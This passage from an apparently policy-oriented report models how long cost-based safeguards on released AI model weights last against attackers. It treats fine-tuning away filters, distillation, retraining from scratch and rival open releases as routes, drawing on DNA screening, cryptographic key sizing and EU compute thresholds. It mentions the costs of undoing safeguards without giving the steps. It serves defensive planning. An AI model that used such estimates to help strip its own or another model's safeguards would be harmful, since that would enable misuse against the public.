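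The range is lopsided. With a hundredfold margin, slow progress adds 2.5 years to the central estimate and fast progress removes only 0.6. Averaging the rates before calculating the date hides this. If the three rates are equally likely, their average of 30.8 a year gives a lifetime of 1.3 years, but the average of the three lifetimes is 2.3 years. The safeguard has a one-in-three chance of lasting three years, which neither average shows and which is usually more useful to a decision-maker. A forecaster should therefore calculate a lifetime for each rate and then report how likely the safeguard is to hold at particular dates.

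The choice of interval can matter as much as the choice of study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the original 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI's review recalculated the interval with newer data and gives the same study a range of 1.5 to 64. With chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, a hundredfold margin lasts 2.0 to 4.7 years on the original interval and 1.0 to 5.7 years on the revised one.

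Summaries of the literature also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of 3 to 60 times. The same hundredfold margin would last 2.1 to 4.2 years using the first range and 1.0 to 3.1 years using the second. A reader who sees only one summary could easily mistake its range for the full uncertainty.

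Which part of the range applies depends on the attacker. The rates of 10 and 50 allow help from existing models and come mostly from large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the argument that small runs gain less. In its example, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so a developer whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop improving. An attacker with a fixed budget gets more compute each year only because chips get cheaper, so in the extreme case chip prices alone would determine g, and a hundredfold margin would last 11.5 years or longer. The effect might be weaker in practice because, as the paper also notes, researchers with limited compute might find algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. For a lone attacker training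 without help from existing models, 2 to 3 remains a better central range for software, with chips alone as the slow case.

The rate g may also change during the forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Those measures track what the best models can do, so they do not give a new value for g, but the acceleration is a reason to try a forecast in which g rises.

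The annual rate g can change over time, since each year simply lowers the natural logarithm of the margin by that year's ln(g). For a hundredfold margin, the logarithm starts at 4.61. Two years at g = 4.2 lower it by 2.87, to 1.74. If g then rises to 14.9, the remaining margin lasts another 0.6 years, so the safeguard expires after 2.6 years instead of the 3.2 years it would last if g stayed at 4.2.

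Errors in the budget or the starting cost shift the date by a fixed amount. If the attacker has $50,000 instead of $10,000, every lifetime based on g = 4.2 is 1.1 years shorter. At g = 1.4, it is 4.8 years shorter, so estimating the budget carefully matters most when costs fall slowly.

### What a stronger safeguard buys

Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to undo adds only ln(10)/ln(g) years to that route. This is 5.8 years at g = 1.49, 1.6 years at g = 4.2, and 0.85 years, or about ten months, at g = 14.9. The next tenfold increase adds the same again, so each extra year of protection costs more than the last. Doubling a safeguard's lifetime requires squaring its margin. A safeguard that costs $1 million to undo has a hundredfold margin against an attacker with $10,000. One that lasted twice as long would need a ten-thousandfold margin, so it would have to cost $100 million to undo,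 which is ten times the cost of training a replacement for a model like Evo 2.

The rate for undoing a safeguard is probably closer to 1.49 than to 4.2, which makes this work look more worthwhile than the EA Forum post implies. But two things limit the benefit.

Improving a safeguard delays an attacker only if undoing it then costs more than the attacker has. Undoing the language-model filter cost up to $200, and that cost would have to rise fiftyfold before the filter delayed someone with $10,000. A further tenfold increase, to $100,000, would delay that person by 5.8 years at g = 1.49.

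Making a safeguard harder to undo also stops helping once another route becomes affordable sooner. In the example with the $40,000 safeguard, raising the cost of undoing it to $400,000 would delay the date when that route becomes affordable from 4.1 years to 11.0. The safeguard would still last 3.7 years, because the cost of distillation would not change. Before paying for more resistance, a developer should check that undoing the safeguard is the route that would become affordable first.

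### Add the chance that someone releases an equivalent model

Because the download route opens on a single day, the simplest way to include it is as a yearly hazard: the chance H that someone releases an equally able model without the safeguard in any one year, given that nobody has done so yet. The chance that none has happened after t years is

**(1 − H)^t**

With H = 20%, that is 51% after three years. Release is more likely than not to come before the cost barrier expires at time T if

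**H > 1 − 0.5^(1/T)**

Cost decides when a barrier ends unless H is above a threshold. That threshold is 33% a year for a barrier that would otherwise last 1.7 years, 19% for one that would last 3.2 years, and 6% for one that would last 11.5 years. It falls because a longer-lasting barrier gives someone more time to release a rival.

The average protection takes both endings into account. It is the average time until either the barrier expires or a rival appears, whichever comes first:

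average protection = (1 − (1 − H)^T) / (−ln(1 − H))

| Yearly chance of release | Median wait for a release | Average protection if cost alone gives 3.2 years | Average protection if cost alone gives 11.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 3.0 years | 8.7 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 75% | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |

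A slower fall in costs nearly triples the protection at 5% a year but adds about two months at 50%, so the exact value of g matters little at the higher rate.

#### General-purpose language models

For abilities that many companies are competing to build, the last row fits the evidence best. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched closed models from four months earlier on individual cyber tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against a whole network. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, likened GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A median wait of six months corresponds to H = 75%.

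A constant hazard is still a crude description of this market, because a rival is unlikely to appear in the first weeks after a closed model reaches a new capability and becomes much more likely as the usual lag passes. Where lag measurements exist, it is better to use them directly, with the range of two to ten months suggested earlier. The lag is counted from the day a closed model first had the capability.

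An equally capable model ends the safeguard only if it is released without equivalent protection. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested 52 models on questions about dangerous biology that they should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, but the best open-weight model refused less than half of the questions. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

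Refusal rates do not measure a rival model's knowledge, so a forecaster comparing the rival with a filtered model still has to test the rival on the filtered subject.

The attacker must also be able to afford to run the rival model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Harder work can cost more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each, so an amateur with that much money could afford one. The page also reports that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the best models from a year or less earlier, so a model as capable as an expensive rival may soon be cheap to run.

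#### Specialised biological models

For a model with few competitors, a forecaster can build H from a count. Epoch AI collected 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. About 23% had open weights, and only 1.4% of those that were not leading language models had any documented safeguard. If n models of comparable ability appear each year, the expected number of open, unprotected ones is roughly

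n × 0.23 × 0.986

If two comparable models are built each year, the expected number of releases is 0.45 a year, which gives a 36% chance of at least one release within a year and a median wait of 1.5 years. If one is built every five years, the chance is about 4% and the median wait is 15 years. At one model a year, a release would be slightly more likely than not to end a barrier that would otherwise last 3.2 years.

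The two shares describe the whole database, which is mostly fairly small academic models. Developers of large models may be more cautious. For example, Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3 were both trained without some dangerous sequences. If a forecaster can list the likely developers and their plans, that list is better evidence than the shares. But the count shows that safeguards are rare enough in biology that the protection from one developer's caution depends heavily on what the others do.

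#### Putting the two together

The chance that a safeguard still holds at a given date is roughly the chance that the attacker still cannot afford any existing route, multiplied by the chance that nobody has released an equivalent. With the three equally likely rates used earlier, a hundredfold margin has a one-in-three chance of lasting three years. If H is 20%, the chance of no release in that time is 0.51, so the combined chance is 0.33 × 0.51, or about 17%.

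Multiplying assumes that the two are independent, but they are somewhat correlated, because rapid software progress would both lower training costs and help other developers release a rival sooner. The chance that the safeguard survives is therefore somewhat higher than 17%, though a more elaborate model would add little when H and g are known only roughly.

### Checklist for someone else's forecast

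- **Does it name one capability, one attacker and one budget?** Without them, a lifetime has no meaning.
- **Does each route have its own date?** A forecast that covers only the cost of undoing the safeguard gives the latest date on which it could expire.
- **Does the starting cost include data, failed attempts and skilled work?** If the test stopped before the capability returned, the cost is only a minimum.
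- **Does each rate describe the cost it is applied to?** *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year in the price of using a model with a fixed capability. Those figures also reflect hardware, pricing and distillation. At 900, a hundredfold training barrier would appear to last eight months.
- **Does anything count twice?** The usual case is a saving from distillation on top of a catch-up rate that already includes it.
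- **Does the rate suit the size of the attacker's training run?** Rates from large runs may be too fast for small ones.
- **Does it give a range of dates?** Look for lifetimes calculated separately at slow, central and fast rates, and for the chance that the safeguard holds at the date that matters.
- **Did the forecaster look for an unprotected equivalent that already exists?** For some uses of Evo 2, this search would have ended the exercise before any calculation.
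- **When does the clock start?** A cost estimate that is a year old has already lost a year of its lifetime. For a rival release, the clock starts when a closed model first has the capability.
- **What would show that it is wrong?** If a $10 million capability really gets cheaper by a factor of 4.2 a year, someone should be able to reproduce it for about $2.4 million a year from now. A forecaster who writes down that figure can correct the rate after one year instead of waiting for the safeguard to fail.

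## Decide what the delay is worth

A cost barrier that lasts one to four years can prevent harm in two ways. It keeps out attackers who would have acted during that time, and it gives defenders time to build defences that will still work after the barrier is gone. Its value depends on how many attackers it keeps out and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### The window before a capability spreads

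The developers with the most computing power usually reach a new capability first. Pilz and colleagues call the time between its discovery and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. In their plan, leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments. Governments then restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment, or pay developers to build defences with their stronger models. For example, a developer could use its best model to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

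In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this window an adaptation buffer and argues that governments should use it rather than try to prevent access forever. A rule aimed at the most advanced models has to cover only a few very large training runs, while a rule aimed at a fixed capability has to cover more people every year as the capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite a real physical bottleneck in enriched uranium.

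Defenders can lengthen the window by using cost-based safeguards to delay its end, or start it earlier by using better testing and forecasting to learn sooner what is coming. A warning that comes six months earlier adds six months of preparation at any value of g. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to undo, by contrast, adds 1.6 years at g = 4.2, and only if no other route opens first.

Some capabilities favour the attacker too strongly for better AI to help the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. But many defences don't need AI. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many pathogens.

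### How long defences take

Let T be the lifetime of the safeguard and D the time until a defence works, both counted from the same day. Without the safeguard, attackers have the capability for D years before the defence is ready. With it, they have D − T years, or none if T is longer than D. So

**years of exposure avoided = min(T, D)**

A safeguard can be useful even if it fails before a defence is ready. If the defence takes four years to develop and the safeguard lasts three, the safeguard removes three of the four years of exposure. The same safeguard removes only two months of exposure if the defence takes two months.

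DNA synthesis screening is the best-documented case. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check the sequence and the customer before they fill an order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the policy back to 2002, when researchers made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended making screening standards mandatory and limiting federal funds to buyers who use compliant sellers. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

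A funding requirement followed only in 2024. The requirement's two stages were due to begin in April 2025 and October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the requirement within 90 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the new policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

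Under the policy, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the US standards agency NIST has tested. Benchtop machines that print DNA must block any job that such software has not authorised.

The policy still exempts privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) say it also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that NIST may not receive enough money to do its part. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would cover private buyers. It would give officials a year after enactment to write the rules, and it describes screening as "a stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy.

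Other countries are also some way from binding rules. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the European Union to adopt a screening mandate in 2027, while Britain's guidance is voluntary. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

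Software patching is much faster. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Mass exploitation typically began within five days, so even a two-month delay would be valuable if defenders received the patches at the start of it. Reworking the security of power grids and water systems, which Toner also recommends, would take much longer.

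| Defence | Time needed | Exposure avoided by a one-year barrier | By a four-year barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching half of known exploited flaws | 55 days | 55 days | 55 days |
| US screening rule, from the 2025 order to full force | 2.4 years | 1 year | 2.4 years |
| Sentinel Bio's 2030 screening targets, from late 2026 | About 3 years | 1 year | About 3 years |
| US screening rule, from the 2006 recommendation | 21 years | 1 year | 4 years |

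The calculation assumes that people start work on the defence at once and that it stops attacks when it is ready. Neither is certain.

### Why a delay may achieve little or do harm

The history of DNA screening suggests that governments do not always make good use of extra time. They had almost two decades in which AI could not have helped anyone make a virus, and in the United States they produced voluntary guidance. However, Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years since 2022, and they name AI among the reasons. Governments may act faster once a threat is visible. If so, a delay is worth most after a leading developer has demonstrated the capability and before others can afford it.

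Defences can also become obsolete. Mehta and Hopkins warn that this may soon happen to screening against a list of known sequences, because AI tools make it easier to generate sequences that are not on the list. If it does, a delay used to set up that screening will have provided only temporary protection.

Better safeguards also take time to invent and adopt. If researchers need two years to develop a safeguard for a model that cost $10 million to train, the ceiling set by training from scratch will have fallen to about $570,000 by then at g = 4.2. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that getting around AI safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

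A single developer can undo the benefit of a delay for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous for open release. It proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter tests for riskier models, but no common standard exists. This objection to delay is hard to answer for general-purpose language models, since open rivals usually appear within months. It is much weaker for specialised scientific models, because few developers can build an equivalent and they could agree on a common practice.

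A safeguard can also make a developer too confident. Suppose a company would otherwise keep a model on its own servers, and an open rival would appear after two years. If the company instead publishes the weights with a safeguard that lasts one year, attackers get the capability a year earlier. A developer should therefore compare a safeguarded release with what it would otherwise do. The safeguard adds protection if the developer would have published the weights anyway, but it may also lead a developer to publish a model that would have been safer to host.

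The best reply to these objections is that cost-based safeguards can still delay attackers with very little money. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo keeps out someone with $1,000 for 6.8 years if falling chip prices are the only thing lowering that cost and no other route opens first. These attackers are far more numerous than well-funded groups, and many would give up at the first serious obstacle.

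The strength of this reply depends on the field. Developers can filter out dangerous knowledge more easily in biology than in cybersecurity, but the safeguard tends to deter fewer people in biology. Computing is a larger share of an attacker's costs in cybersecurity, whereas most people with $1,000 who might misuse biology also lack a laboratory. The main exception is a trained scientist with free use of a laboratory.

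DNA screening also hinders skilled lone attackers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 quotes, hopes the new policy will lead suppliers to screen all customers, making synthetic DNA harder for these attackers to get. If an AI safeguard and a screening rule each independently stopped half of them, together they would stop three quarters. The real figure would be lower, because someone with enough skill and money to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other.

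### Barriers that defenders can raise again

Cryptographers have long designed protections on the assumption that computing will get cheaper. In 2001, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, which uses almost the same reasoning as the lifetime formula. They took a 56-bit key as adequate for commercial use in 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the length needed in year y is about

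56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

Rounded up, this gives 78 bits for 2010 and 86 for 2020. In the lifetime formula, an attacker's reach therefore grows by a factor of 1.7 a year. For the RSA system, which attackers can break by factoring large numbers, Lenstra and Verheul also expected better algorithms to halve the work every 18 months, which raises the yearly growth factor to 2.7.

Delay grows with the logarithm of the attacker's cost, which limits safeguards on AI weights but helps cryptographers. Adding ten bits to a key makes an attacker's work about a thousand times greater, which adds 13 years of delay by this formula and almost no work for the user. AI developers have no comparable way to multiply the cost of undoing a safeguard.

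Niels Provos and David Mazières built the adjustment into the password scheme itself. Computer systems store each password in a scrambled form called a hash, so a thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords and hash each guess. In *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (1999), they noted that the standard Unix method could hash fewer than four passwords a second when it was introduced in 1976. By 1999 a fast workstation could hash more than 200,000 a second, which meant the speed had grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

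The password-hashing function bcrypt has an adjustable work factor, and raising it by one doubles the work for each guess. If chip performance grows 1.49-fold a year, an administrator could offset the gain by raising the work factor by one about every 21 months. Logins don't have to take longer, because the system's own chips improve too.

Even these barriers can't be raised for anything an attacker has already copied. Someone who recorded an encrypted message in 2001 can attack it with the computers of 2026, even if the sender now uses longer keys. Likewise, once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't strengthen the safeguards in that copy.

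| Barrier | How the defender can raise it | What keeps the old protection |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Use longer keys for new messages | Messages already recorded |
| Password hashing | Raise the cost setting and rehash at the next login | Hashes already stolen |
| DNA screening | Update the list of dangerous sequences and the software | DNA already sold and machines not covered |
| Hosted AI model | Change the filters or the model, or withdraw it | Answers users have already collected |
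| Released AI weights | Protect the next model better | Every copy already downloaded |

A fixed barrier therefore needs a much larger margin at the start. To last three years at g = 4.2, it must initially cost 74 times the attacker's budget. If its owner could raise it every six months, it would only need to cost about twice the attacker's budget each time.

An adjustable barrier helps only if someone adjusts it in time. According to NTI, the US screening policy calls for a review at least every four years, but many of the safeguard lifetimes calculated earlier are shorter than that. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, but its duties depend on funding.

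### How a compute threshold in law ages

A legal threshold based on training compute erodes for the same reason. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this classes it as a model with systemic risk, which brings the heaviest obligations. GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in 2023. If the compute needed for the same ability has since fallen threefold a year, an equivalent model would now take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold.

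Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^25 operations, though they do not change how many operations a model needs. At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $33 million. If prices fell by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would cost about $12 million after three years. The threshold would then cover more developers, while models with the capabilities that originally justified it fell below it.

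Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. The European Parliament and the member states can object before a change takes effect. The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in that category.

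However, it is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so keeping up with them could mean raising the threshold as they grow. Models with a dangerous capability that now takes less compute to train would then fall even further below it. Lowering the threshold to catch those models would also bring in a growing number of ordinary ones. A compute threshold suits rules for leading developers, but rules about a fixed danger need a test of what the model can do.

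The gap is wider for modified models. Gomes notes that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. The fine-tuning attacks on the Deep Ignorance models used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, so they would have used about 1/600 of the threshold compute.

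### Which models to protect

A cost-based safeguard is most likely to be worthwhile when the following conditions hold:

- The developer has good reasons to publish the weights and would do so without the safeguard.
- No equally capable open model exists without the safeguard, and none of the likely developers plans to release one soon.
- The dangerous knowledge is separable from what legitimate users need, and the data that would restore it is not freely available.
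- Undoing the safeguard is the first route the attacker could afford.
- Computing or data makes up a large enough share of the attacker's total costs to change what the attacker can do.
- Someone is already building a defence that could be ready before the safeguard expires or soon afterwards.

A specialised biological model trained on unpublished laboratory data could meet most of these conditions, but a general-purpose language model that trails the best open release meets few. If the first condition fails, hosting is usually better, because the developer can correct mistakes. Pilz and colleagues also suggest giving the weights only to responsible researchers, which keeps some of the benefit of outside scrutiny.

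### What to publish with the safeguard

A developer who claims that a safeguard delays misuse should say by how long and on what assumptions. The example below uses a hypothetical protein model that costs $10 million to train, is released in January 2027 and has no open rival.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability and threshold | 90% of the way back to an unfiltered model's score on a named test |
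| Attacker budget | $10,000 left for the AI capability |
| Tested budget | Capability returned after $50,000 of computing, data and failed attempts |
| Assumed rate of decline | 1.4 to 2.1 a year for undoing the safeguard, 4.2 for training from scratch |
| Expected expiry | Between March 2029 and October 2031 |
| Review date | March 2028 |
| Reasons for an earlier review | A cheaper attack, publication of the missing data or release of an unprotected equivalent |

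In this example, the fallback measure takes a year to put in place, so the review date falls a year before the earliest expiry date. The review can prompt warnings to DNA suppliers and governments and stop the developer from relying on the same safeguard for its next model, but it cannot strengthen the safeguard in weights that people have already downloaded.

Publishing the budget might help an attacker plan. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues want DNA suppliers to preserve some uncertainty about which company would fill a malicious buyer's order. Secrecy protects model weights less well, because an attacker can test a downloaded model in private as often as they like. A reasonable compromise is to publish the cost and the kind of test but withhold the exact settings and data.

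### When to spend the money elsewhere

A rough calculation can show whether a safeguard is worth its price. Let λ be the yearly chance that someone whom the safeguard excludes would otherwise carry out a successful attack, and h the harm from that attack in dollars:

**benefit = λ × h × min(T, D)**

Suppose λ is 1 in 10,000, h is $10 billion and a defence will take five years. Each year of delay is then worth $1 million. The safeguard in the example lasts between 2.2 and 4.8 years, so it is worth between $2.2 million and $4.8 million. If its filter used less than 1% of the training compute, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would cost less than $100,000. The figures for λ and h are invented, but the filter would be a good investment even if the resulting value were ten times too high.

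Suppose the developer could spend another $5 million to make the safeguard ten times as expensive to undo. Training from scratch would still become affordable after 4.8 years, so the improvement would add 2.6 years of delay in the fast case and almost nothing in the slow one. It would therefore be worth at most $2.6 million. A further tenfold improvement would add nothing in either case.

The value of λ is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody can measure it directly. It includes only attackers whom the safeguard stops. If every would-be attacker either can download another model or cannot afford the rest of the attack anyway, λ is close to zero and making the safeguard last longer adds almost no benefit.

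In such cases, the money would be better spent on defences that work whichever model the attacker uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls for more of this work alongside efforts to change what models can do. DNA screening also applies to attackers who use no AI. But Drew Endy of Stanford, whom 王 quotes, doubts that NIST will have the money to run the new system. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that screening leaves open other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.
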